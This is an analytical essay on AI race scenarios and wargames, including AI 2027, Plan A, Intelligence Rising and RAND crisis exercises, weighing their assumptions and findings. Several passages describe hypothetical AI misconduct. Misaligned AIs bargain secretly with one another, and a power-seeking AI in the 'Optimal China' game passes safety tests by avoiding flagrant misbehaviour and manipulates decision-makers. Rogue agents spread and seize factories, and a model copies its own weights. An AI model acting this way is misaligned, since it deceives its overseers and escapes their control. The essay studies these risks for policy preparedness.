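In both endings, China wants a slowdown and the two governments fail to agree on one. In the race ending, the misaligned AI systems later bargain with each other without people knowing. In the slowdown ending, American leaders still control their own AI, and the United States later makes a deal with China's AI. According to the summary, a race to superintelligence ends in war, a deal or "effective surrender". Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the story, explained the reasoning in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on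 his blog Astral Codex Ten. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, and China expects the United States to have it three months earlier, Chinese leaders may have to choose between accepting defeat and taking drastic action, such as attacking American data centres. Both governments can foresee this, which gives them a reason to negotiate first. Alexander offered this as his own view and left readers to judge how likely a deal is.

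His argument depends on governments believing that superintelligence is close and that a lead of a few months in developing it would be decisive, which they may not. If China's leaders doubted either claim, they could respond to falling behind in the ordinary way, by spending more.

### What the group has changed since April 2025

In July 2025 the group added a year and a half to its median forecast for when an AI would first outperform the best human programmers. In a November 2025 note, the writers explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, and that their medians were already somewhat later. They replaced a graph in December 2025 after finding a mistake in how they had generated its curve.

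Later dates would also give American companies longer to secure their weights and China longer to build up its chip industry. The person who defended the compute forecast against the Huawei criticism thought China had a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030. A theft in 2031 could therefore benefit China at a time when it was no longer short of chips.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) also narrows OpenBrain's lead over its American competitors. In *AI 2027*, that lead is large, so China is the rival that matters when the committee votes. The new story gives OpenBrain two American rivals, each one month behind, because several American companies were close together at the start of 2026. A company in that position would lose its lead to an American rival before it lost it to China, so preventing China from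 stealing the weights would remove only part of the pressure to hurry.

The biggest addition is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that the AI Futures Project also calls Plan A. It describes what the group thinks governments should do and isn't a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China agree to hold it back until 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Companies in several countries would keep improving their models, but slowly. In their introduction to a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe the deal as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster.

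In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander calls the plan a wish list. He also credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid spread of AI coding agents in early 2026. If he is right, that supports the scenario's forecast of AI progress but provides little evidence of how Washington and Beijing would behave.

The main objection to Plan A concerns what each government would have to give up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts China by offering it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and an eventual place near the front. Washington would probably refuse those concessions, and Beijing would see a deal that kept the United States clearly ahead as containment. This objection holds even if inspectors can detect every violation.

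If China cheated by running a secret project, the writers estimate a less than 10 percent chance that the project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win. They conclude that China would have no reason to try. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China might gain from slowing the United States even if its secret project failed.

The chance of success also depends on how much research a small hidden site can do. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a site with 5 percent of the earlier compute works at about 22 percent of the earlier pace, rather than the 5 percent the writers assumed in 2025. That difference could matter a great deal over a ten-year agreement.

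A plan for both governments also needs an audience in both countries. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* mostly examined coverage from the first few days after the story came out in 2025. Many of those media reports left out China, DeepCent and the race.

### Inside the group's exercise

The AI Futures Project's exercise lasts at least six hours and starts players shortly before the climax of a story of this kind. One recent game began about nine months before superintelligence. Players took the roles of the American and Chinese governments, the leading AI companies, Europe, the AI safety community and the AI itself.

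Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, played the AI as a rogue in the run he wrote up in 2025 in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. If the AI is rogue from the start, a run can show how people respond to a misaligned AI, but not how likely companies are to build one. The more recent game left the AI's goals partly to chance. The AI player drew them from a set that included aligned goals, misaligned ones and mixtures of the two, and the other players had to work out which goals the AI had.

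One person can't act out millions of copies of an AI, so this game grouped them by who controlled the computers. Copies in OpenAI's data centres made up 20 percent of all the AI in the world at the start and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest groups controlled roughly 90 percent of the compute, the money and the access to powerful people. A reader objected that copies of one model can have very different goals depending on each user's instructions, so the real world would contain thousands or millions of separate AIs. The reply was that the copies in a company's data centres would mostly work from similar instructions, so a handful of large groups is a fair approximation.

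A game master decides the results of the players' actions. The participant who complained about improvised rulings had played another AI game, which took 90 minutes, and thought it had taught about as much. Quick rulings do the most damage when a player tries something the organisers haven't thought of, and such moves are the main thing players can add to a written scenario.

### A cautious America and a cautious China

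One participant compared two variants of the exercise that they had played. In both, one government was competent and very worried about losing control of AI, more so than the participant expected the real government to be.

In the first variant, which resembled Plan A, the US government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

In the second exercise, "Optimal China", the worried government was China's. It considered human extinction and American dominance through AI equally unacceptable. The other human players acted as they thought their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily.

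The participant attributed the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. The United States had more compute, so it could expect to win the race if it accepted some risk of an AI takeover. China expected to lose, so when the United States proposed a pause, almost any agreement that promised China a share of the future was an improvement. When China proposed the pause, it was asking the United States to give up a likely win. China could make its own AI safer and put all its resources into closing the compute gap, but neither gave an unwilling American government a reason to stop. Economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's proposal either, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

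Worry about the danger can also change the bargaining. With RAND's payoffs, even a likely winner may prefer mutual restraint if it takes the danger seriously enough. The American players believed the danger was real in the Plan A variant but not in "Optimal China". If the Chinese side had convinced them in that game, it might have got its pause without offering anything else.

The AI in "Optimal China" made that harder. It sought power but kept to some ethical limits. In safety tests, the American companies looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided, so they found nothing wrong. The AI was also highly persuasive. The participant thought afterwards that once AI passes a certain level, every important decision-maker needs AI advisers, which can then exploit any conflict between people. The participant wasn't sure that real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in the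 exercises. If they are less persuasive, the AIs' easy victory is poor evidence about a real race, although the American refusal to pause would still need an explanation.

In "Optimal China", conventional missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's compute. This made Taiwan more important, because new chips now made up a larger share of what was left. Dean's forecast for 2027 gives a rough sense of the scale. He expected factories to produce 60 million units that year, or about 5 million a month, and the world to have 100 million by the end of the year. A month's production would then equal 5 percent of the total. If strikes destroyed three quarters of the total, it would equal 20 percent of the remaining 25 million. Most of that production would come from Taiwan, so whoever controlled the island could rebuild much faster.

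The participant pointed out that this could happen without any attack. If researchers found a much more efficient kind of AI that needed a new type of chip, much of the old chips' importance would shift to the factories that could make the new type.

Kokotajlo disagreed with part of the participant's conclusion. He accepted that China's position was difficult but thought its side could have played more boldly, above all by pressing for a deal early in the game. He wanted to try the scenario again to see whether China could win. The starting date matters because nine months is very little time to find allies, negotiate a treaty and build the means to verify it. A game that began three years before superintelligence would give China more options, such as building data centres and persuading Americans of the danger.

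Two runs are too few to settle this. In the Plan A variant, the cautious country also had more compute, so the games can't show whether a cautious China would succeed with as much compute as the United States, or whether a cautious United States with less compute would fail in the same way.

### When a scenario and its exercises share assumptions

In *AI 2027*, a frightened Chinese government asks for a pause and a winning American government refuses. Players in "Optimal China" acted out much the same exchange. Although the methods differ, the results aren't independent, because the same group designed both the story and the game, using similar assumptions. OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's compute in the story, and OpenAI's data centres started with 20 percent of the world's AI in the game. Both leave China only months to act.

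The reasoning is circular. Suppose the organisers of an exercise believe that AI research will accelerate sharply and that compute decides who wins. They start the game close to superintelligence, give the United States more chips, and judge the players' moves accordingly. The American side usually refuses to pause. The organisers find this convincing and put it into a written scenario. Later games take their starting conditions from that scenario, and the new players, some of whom have read it, also refuse to pause. After a few rounds, many games and a detailed scenario agree, but the original beliefs are no better supported than at the start.

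The AI Futures Project received comments on *AI 2027* from more than 100 people and took some of its inputs, such as the growth in chip efficiency, from measured trends. The circularity is worse for political judgements, such as how a President would answer a Chinese offer, because there are no measured trends for those.

The same assumptions also appear outside the group's own games. The compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, draws heavily on Dean's. Gan's formal model of a pause takes its rate of diffusion from another AI Futures Project scenario. Tremlett (2026), in the discussion thread *AI 2040*, lists six writers for Plan A, four of whom had also written *AI 2027*. A government adviser who found all of these in agreement would partly be seeing the same estimates repeated.

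The exercises can still be useful to the people who run them. The writers say theirs forced them to be much more concrete than discussions of the subject usually are. Somebody has to decide what Brazil does or where the missiles land, and a vague idea often fails at that point. Some of the insights also don't depend on the game. Taiwan's growing importance after the strikes follows from arithmetic that anyone can redo with different numbers. The American refusal to pause is less certain, because it depends on what the players and the game master believed about real governments.

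A group could make the results less circular by varying the game's assumptions. It could give China 5 percent of the world's compute in one game and 30 percent in another, or let AI research accelerate much more slowly. It could also have the rulings made by a game master who rejects the project's view of how fast AI will advance. If the American side still refused under all of these conditions, the original assumptions would explain less of the refusal. "Optimal China" was a start because it changed which government was cautious, and Kokotajlo has encouraged a reader to design another variant.

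## Intelligence Rising: 43 games with teams for both countries

Intelligence Rising is a partial check on the AI Futures Project's games, because different people designed it and began work years before *AI 2027* came out. It also covers more time. The AI Futures Project's exercise starts shortly before superintelligence, while a game of Intelligence Rising often spans ten to fourteen years, according to CSER. That gives players many chances to spy on each other, form alliances and break promises.

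*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects what the game's three senior facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. The study appeared in the journal *Futures*, following a 2024 preprint.

### The rules

In 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge, took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI. It ended badly and gave him the idea for Intelligence Rising. In the early versions, players could try anything and the facilitator decided what happened. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) described a version with fixed rules for AI research. The designers moved the game online in 2020.

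The standard game has four teams. Two are governments, normally the United States and China, and two are technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years and takes about half an hour:

1. The teams negotiate, together or in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, from a treaty to a blockade. It can keep an action secret, but at least one of the two must be public.
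3. Each team assigns all of its AI researchers to projects, openly or in secret. The projects form a technology tree, in which finishing one technology opens up the next.
4. The facilitator resolves every team's choices at once, usually with dice, and describes how the world has changed. Only the team concerned learns the result of a secret action.

Some of these details come from *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of briefing slides for players. One card in the slides represents a general language model. A team that develops it gains research talent and unlocks a commercial product, which adds to its budget, and automated propaganda, which adds to its soft power.

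Soft power is a team's ability to persuade people and attract talent. Hard power is military strength, and cyber power covers both hacking and defence against it. Together with the budget, these scores determine what a team can do. They also matter for winning:

- A team wins if it safely develops the most advanced AI on the tree.
- A team also wins if one of its four scores stays 3 points above the next highest for a full turn.
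- Everyone loses if global stability, a score that all the teams share, falls to zero.
- Everyone loses if any team develops the most advanced AI without enough safety measures.

The designers call the most advanced level "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be either AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues its own goals, or a broad collection of AI services. A team that builds either one rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Facilitators differed in how they judged safety, so the same system could have had better odds of being safe in one game than in another.

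### One act of espionage, from choice to result

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a secret Chinese operation to infiltrate Alphabet, monitor its research and copy some of it. If the Chinese team suspected Alphabet of hiding a project, it could use its secret action for this operation and its public action to propose joint safety research. Alphabet would have to choose its own actions without knowing about the operation.

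The facilitator then considers both teams' cyber power and rolls the dice in private. Each die succeeds on a 5 or 6, a one-in-three chance. The published rules don't specify how to compare the two sides, but a simple method would be to roll one die per point of cyber power, with the attack succeeding if the attacker rolls more successes. With 5 points against 3, the Chinese team would succeed about 55 percent of the time. If Alphabet and the US government pooled their cyber power to reach 5 too, the attack would still succeed about 37 percent of the time. Teams in the real games did pool their defences, and some attacks still succeeded.

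If the operation succeeds, the Chinese team gains research it didn't have to do and can build on it next turn. Alphabet may not know that it has lost anything. If the operation fails and Alphabet finds out, it can't respond until the next turn, two years later in the game.

Players steal "AI R&D secrets", which Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare to model weights. The game therefore doesn't clearly distinguish stealing a finished model from stealing the knowledge of how to build one. The difference matters when compute is unequal, because a team that steals the methods can also use them in its own later models.

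### The evidence behind the study

The 43 games add up to almost 200 hours of play. Avin facilitated 20 of them, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, including some that they facilitated together. All three helped design the game and are authors of the study.

Alexander Saeri, the fourth author, hadn't facilitated any of the games. To refresh the facilitators' memories, he gave each of them a document based on forms they had filled in after games. The facilitators separately listed what they thought policymakers should know, which events kept recurring and how their own views had changed. Saeri then led a session in which they grouped their answers.

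Forms existed for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, the facilitators relied on memory and, in some cases, a report they had written for the client. Most of the findings therefore come with phrases like "often" or "in quite a few games" instead of counts. Dramatic games are easier to remember, which could make theft and war seem more common than they were.

### Theft, alliances and broken agreements

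Spying was among the most common events. Governments did more of it than companies, and the US and China both spied on each other. In one of the study's examples, the US government and Microsoft target a secret Tencent project. Players also used older methods, such as bribing a rival company's employees.

Early in a game, teams used cyber power to steal or sabotage research. The facilitators found that, later in a game, one alliance surprisingly often led in cyber power while the other led in AI research. The alliance that was behind in research could then steal what it lacked. A theft on the last turn could change which alliance was winning within minutes. Some thefts led to attacks and others to negotiations. Sometimes nobody responded, and both alliances went on to build their systems.

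*AI 2027* has one decisive theft of a model's weights. In Intelligence Rising, a team can try to steal something every turn, which gives the side with less compute a way to keep up. In the earlier calculation, where one side had six times as much compute, the gap stayed small with repeated theft but not with a single theft.

More than one team often built radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and a single failure ruined the ending for everyone. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe 64 percent of the time, and three would all be safe 51 percent of the time. A late theft can therefore make disaster more likely just by adding another system. The model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out this danger because only the winner's system affects the outcome.

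The teams usually split along national lines. The Chinese government and its company often sat at the same table and planned together without being told to. American companies also sided with Washington, but they hid things from it more often and usually wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation. The US government took full control of companies less often than China did. Players very rarely used the Defense Production Act, which the President uses in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

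Agreements made near the end usually failed. The teams were short of time and often couldn't find terms that suited both countries. In the few games where they did agree to slow down or to develop the final system together, at least one party usually cheated. Results were best when the players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on ways to check compliance. Avin and colleagues had reported in 2019 that cooperation was easier to establish if it began early.

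American elections made agreements harder to keep. The US team faced an election every two turns, and when a Republican replaced a Democrat, the new president often abandoned earlier commitments. Much of this depended on how people chose to play a Republican president, and the facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing one party's president to playing the other's.

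No team delayed the final system because of an immediate safety concern. Facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game, and many of the players already knew about the risks. Delay may have seemed pointless when a rival was about to finish anyway. Players may also have been imitating executives they considered reckless, and losing a game is much less serious than losing control of a real AI system.

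In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The facilitators came away much more worried about a war over AI. They also came to think that a good result often required an agreement protecting both countries' independence, because without one the losing side could see its rival's success as a threat to its own existence.

### Taiwan and the supply of chips

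Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that compute was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan in around a third of the most recent games, but they don't specify how many games that includes. If they meant the last twelve, a third would be four games. China's actions went as far as an invasion to take control of TSMC's chip plants.

China's seizure of the chip plants in Taiwan set American companies back and gave China its own supply of chips if it could restart production. The games assumed that TSMC's planned plants in Arizona would be running by 2026 or 2027, and the paper warns that a later start would make the loss of Taiwan worse. In other games, China blockaded the island or disrupted its exports.

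Even so, the facilitators concluded that Taiwan was important but rarely decided the game. A cut in the chip supply slowed AI research without stopping it, and damaged trust and global stability even when the fighting stayed limited. War could also destroy data centres, as the missile strikes did in the "Optimal China" exercise. Teams at war lost researchers and safety work, and had a reason to rush. The facilitators never saw military conflict improve a game's outcome.

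A blockade is tempting under these rules because China keeps any advantage from slowing its rivals, while all four teams share the loss of global stability. The stability score usually falls anyway, from 7 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. A real Chinese government would also face lost trade, casualties and other harms that the game covers only roughly, so an outcome in a third of games doesn't imply a one-in-three chance of an invasion.

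The invasions may also reflect what people believed about AI at the time. When the designers wrote the rules in 2019, they thought talented researchers were the main source of advantage, because so many of the best worked at DeepMind. Compute attracted more attention later, and a player who believes chips decide the race has a stronger reason to care about Taiwan.

### How the game represents compute

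The standard rules combine compute, researchers and data in a single measure of research capacity. When China blockades Taiwan, the facilitator has to judge how much to reduce the American teams' capacity.

Compute mattered so much in the games that the designers created a separate mechanism for it at a participant's request. The study doesn't explain how the mechanism works. If a single score covered both research and compute, a country with excellent researchers and few chips would look the same as one with weak researchers and many chips. A separate compute score could show that a team had stolen a good model but lacked the chips to run many copies of it.

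The dice also affect how much unequal resources matter. In the 2019 rules, a team rolls one die for each unit of research talent it puts into a project. If a single 5 or 6 were enough to finish the project, a team using six units would have a 91 percent chance of finishing each turn, and a team using two would have a 56 percent chance. Three times the talent would therefore make the project only about 1.6 times as fast, which is close to the square-root assumption in the earlier calculation. A large team could still run more projects at once, so its overall advantage would be greater.

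### How the rules encourage these results

Cyber power helps a team steal research and protect its own, and a big enough lead in it wins the game outright. Teams can build it up in secret, while a military build-up is usually visible. Some AI technologies on the tree also add cyber capabilities. A team that wants to win therefore has good reasons to invest in cyber power, and once it has, spying is an obvious use for it.

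Secret research strengthens the incentive to spy, because a team that can't see its rivals' projects can't otherwise find out how far ahead they are. But players also spied on each other in the early free-form games, before there was a cyber score, so the rules don't explain all of the espionage. The rules have probably made spying more frequent and more decisive, though nobody has tested this by playing the same game without them.

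Several other findings also follow partly from the design:

- **Racing.** Teams must use all their researchers every turn. They can put them on safety or commercial products, but they can't leave them idle.
- **Slow governments.** The designers deliberately let companies race ahead and create problems for governments that fail to plan. The finding that governments usually lagged behind is partly a result of that choice.
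- **Nationalisation.** An American attempt to take over a company has to pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress and the courts. This helps to explain why China did it more often.
- **Cheating.** After some agreements, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply or cheat. The question reminds players that cheating is possible. On the last turn, they also have no later rounds in which to suffer for it.

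An online game that its players later wrote up shows how such incentives can combine. The Chinese team used secret moves from the start to build cyber power. The US team spent six years of game time on an agreement to stop most research that would make AI more capable and to work on safety instead. A naval clash near Taiwan ended quickly because the agreement required peace. In one draft, the Chinese player left out a promise not to hack, and the US team signed it without noticing the omission.

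China then came close to winning on cyber power alone. To prevent this, the US team agreed to ignore it if Alphabet researched cyber weapons in violation of the agreement, but Alphabet pursued AGI instead. China attacked the company's headquarters and servers, which left Alphabet with only one die to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. The United States responded with nuclear weapons, but China still won through its lead in cyber power.

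One of the American players regretted giving in so easily and complained that one team could win or everyone could lose, but the teams couldn't all win together. Without the rule about a 3-point lead, the US team would have had less reason to break an agreement it had spent years negotiating. If the rules had allowed a shared victory, the game might have ended very differently.

The designers also chose to make AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, to show players that it might surprise them. They later found that the accelerated pace was closer to reality than they had thought. That makes the game's technology more believable, but it doesn't show that its governments behave realistically.

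### The players and the authors' own doubts

Most of the players already knew a good deal about AI. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training for such work. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are especially concerned about AI risk. These had 20 to 60 participants each. The other 38 usually had 8 to 12:

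| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and charities | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Other training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

The list has no category for government officials. Expertise in AI helps players choose realistic research projects, but not judge how a president would weigh a war against an election. Of the 35 games not played entirely online, 21 were in Britain, 7 were in the United States and none were in China. Most players came from Europe or the United States and felt less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones.

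Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game, ran it and wrote about it, and they acknowledge that they may have steered the stories in particular directions. They recruited new facilitators through people they knew. They also regularly discussed their games with each other, so their agreement on a finding isn't the same as three separate observations. The study pools online and in-person games, although players were often more attentive and creative in person.

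The authors left out every game that used a "policy tree", which they introduced in 2023 and based on existing research on policies for governing advanced AI. The omission makes the 43 games more comparable, but it leaves out an obvious test of why government teams in those games struggled to think of effective regulations. If teams with a policy tree did much better, a lack of ideas would explain part of the problem. If they did no better, the pressure of the race would be a more likely explanation.

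### The game since 2024

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reported that by March 2025 players could represent newer companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A shortened game took about three hours, although Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to make a shorter version hadn't worked. He preferred the board game to the online one because online players tended to start checking their email. He hoped to run it in Washington, especially for members of the Trump administration, to persuade them that developing AI safely requires some coordination between competitors.

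CSER lists five versions of the game, including a free-form one for senior decision-makers and another for large groups. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game since 2022, and the team has trained more facilitators since 2023. Games run by people who didn't design the rules would be useful to compare with the first 43, particularly if those facilitators kept a written record of each.

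The organisers also survey players before and after the game, and CSER has said that academic papers will follow. The game is partly meant to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to players. Surveys can measure whether it does that, but a player who leaves more worried about a race hasn't necessarily learned how likely one is.

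## Crisis exercises for American and European officials

RAND's crisis exercises last only two hours, so they can attract people who would rarely give a whole day to a game, including former deputy secretaries of federal departments. The study of Intelligence Rising has no category for government officials, and RAND's series partly fills that gap. The short format limits players to giving advice. No team plays China, so players learn about it through briefings. The exercises can therefore show how Americans reason about a Chinese AI programme, but not how the two governments would react to each other.

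### How RAND turns a discussion into findings

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why RAND started the series. They think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly through laws and rules made in advance. They think it will more likely make policy during crises, so it should work out beforehand what it would need to know and do. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

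Each player in the simulated National Security Council speaks for a department but doesn't have to imitate the person who runs it. The expert introduces all of China's actions in two briefings. If a player asks how Beijing would respond to new sanctions, the others can guess, but nobody has the job of deciding.

Notetakers record the discussion. After several runs of a scenario, the RAND analysts who watched compare the notes to identify the judgements on which the advice depended, the capabilities the players wished the government had, and the plans they wanted ready in advance. The analysts also include needs that a discussion implied but nobody stated. The resulting list of questions and needs is therefore partly inferred by observers, and it does not show which policy worked best.

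Girven's figures for October 2025 give an average of 13 or 14 people per run. The reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift together cover 20 runs, a small part of the hundreds that RAND now claims.

Many of the players aren't officials. The four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Eleven of the 17 officials took part in the same run, which had no analysts. Another run had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior ones. RAND chose officials mainly for their work on AI policy or national security, and people already invited recommended some of them. The groups therefore probably knew more about AI than a real cabinet would.

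Philanthropic donors, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, pay for part of the work. Both have long supported research on AI risk. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI denies that donors influence its findings.

### Two Moonshots: speed up or seek an understanding

In the first turn of Two Moonshots, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support. It claims that its system has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI.

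The players couldn't check either claim. China's deadline implies that enough money could produce AGI in a year, and the American company has an interest in being believed. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players in six runs wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. A player who imagines a system that can do most office work might expect years of gradual adoption, while one who imagines a system that rapidly designs better successors might think the President has only weeks.

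The players disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to consider measures that would help American developers but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. They wanted an aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

Players also disagreed about safety. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's, while those who worried more about the technology's dangers were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

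These disagreements are about how large the prize and the danger are, which also determines whether RAND's formal model is a prisoner's dilemma. The link between belief and advice is partly logical, since anyone who thinks that losing the race is the worst outcome will favour speed. Knowing the link still helps officials identify what they would need to find out. For example, good evidence that an AGI lead would last only a few months should weaken the case for rushing.

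How long the American company's lead lasts also depends on theft, so officials can't judge the lead's value without judging the company's security. The premise of Two Moonshots doesn't include a theft, although a company that had just claimed to have AGI would be one of the most attractive targets in the world. An extra inject reporting that China had copied the model would force players who believed the lead was durable to explain why.

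Some of the help that players considered giving AI developers could also make a theft more damaging. Players often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they discussed giving developers access to sensitive or even classified government data. AI models can reproduce parts of their training data, so a rival that stole the weights of a model trained on classified files might also get some of the secrets.

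The scenario also settles in advance whether China is racing. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers that question open. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he argues that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. If the players' intelligence agencies had disagreed about China's aims, the players might have been less willing to accept the risks of a crash programme.

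### Robot Insurgency: who gets the blame

Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack from an unknown source. It hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

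In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop it spreading | Essential partner |

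The players thought these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to cooperate closely on network security. The players also favoured more aggressive action because they were unsure whether more attacks were coming.

All four groups discussed who was responsible, and players in each suggested investing in faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening defences for critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

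The same problem could arise if an AI company found that its model's weights had been copied. The thief might be China, another state, a criminal group or an employee, or the model might have copied its own weights to outside computers. Officials who suspected China would be more inclined to retaliate, but if the model had escaped, Washington might need Chinese help to contain it. Robot Insurgency didn't test this case, but it suggests that a government should decide how much proof it needs before it retaliates.

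Players in all four groups wanted China's help once they knew rogue AI agents were responsible. They wanted the American and Chinese governments to set up a private line of communication about rogue AI before a crisis, so that officials would already be familiar with the problem and with each other. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was busy with the attack. Moving forces to deter them could make the request for China's help less believable.

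The two governments have since begun to talk about such a channel. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to arrange further talks.

The agreement between all four groups is stronger evidence because the groups differed, with one made up entirely of officials and another almost entirely of analysts. But the scenario makes cooperation hard to reject, because the AI agents threaten every country and no government backs them. In a harder version of the second turn, the agents could be copies of a Chinese model, or of an American model that China had stolen. Each government could then blame the other while still needing its help.

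The demand for better tracing has a similar weakness. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, and the players concluded that they needed a way to identify attackers. In Two Moonshots, players had to respond to technical claims they couldn't check, and they wanted a way to check them. The same thing happened in Viral Uplift, where an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

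Each of these needs may be real. Hodgson, Horton and Malone, for instance, recommend more government AI expertise and more resilient infrastructure in a separate RAND report, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (2025). But participants will usually want whatever information an exercise takes away, so the exercise can't show that this information is worth more than something the scenario left in place.

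Smith and colleagues planned a better test, in which players in some later runs might be able to trace the attack quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure. If players still gave poor or conflicting advice when they knew who was responsible, faster tracing would be less valuable than the original runs suggested.

### The European exercises: losing control of the developer

RAND Europe ran exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played members of a national cabinet. In the scenario, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks, and the government has publicly backed and funded the company that developed it.

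That relationship gives the government influence. It can make further funding conditional on better safeguards, use its position as a customer to get information, or seek limits on who may use the model. But using this influence is awkward because, as Shamir and colleagues describe, ministers would have to admit that their own policy had failed and turn against a company they had promoted as a national asset. They also have no independent way to assess the model, so they depend on the company's account of how dangerous it is.

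In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government loses most of its influence over the problem without making any new mistake. Criminals can switch to the new model, so stricter controls on FlowGPT would mostly affect its legitimate users. The new model's developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

A stolen model would put a government in a similar position. The victim's government can regulate the company that made the model, but it can't make a foreign thief keep the company's safeguards. It can still make the stolen model harder to run, for example by restricting chips. A state thief would probably keep its copy secret, though, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can use an open-weight model. If the thief published the weights, that difference would disappear.

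Control over compute could have given the cabinets some influence even in the second turn. Criminals need hardware to run many copies of a large model, and some would rent it from cloud companies that European governments can regulate. Regulation would help less with a smaller model, and hardly at all if the model ran well on a few ordinary computers.

The officials then considered using simulated attacks to find weaknesses in critical systems, and debated whether to share intelligence only with a small group of trusted countries or more widely, possibly including adversaries. They wanted international arrangements that could start quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow. They also wanted to agree in advance when AI-enabled attacks would count as a national crisis, since they had spent time debating what kind of event they were facing. The Americans in Robot Insurgency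 had instead debated who the attacker was.

### When the United States would be the thief

In the usual storyline, China steals an American model. Stokes recommends that Washington also prepare to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology" if China develops it first. Reverse engineering means studying a product to work out how its makers built it.

He thinks China's alleged history of taking American intellectual property would justify such an operation, but he acknowledges that for decades American intelligence agencies haven't been organised to collect technological secrets. If they needed years to rebuild that ability, a government that waited for China to reach AGI before starting would be too late.

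Unequal compute would favour the thief in this case, because the United States would have more compute than its victim. In the earlier calculation, a seven-month gap opened within a year of the theft. Here that gap would be an American lead, so a theft could put the United States ahead as well as let it catch up.

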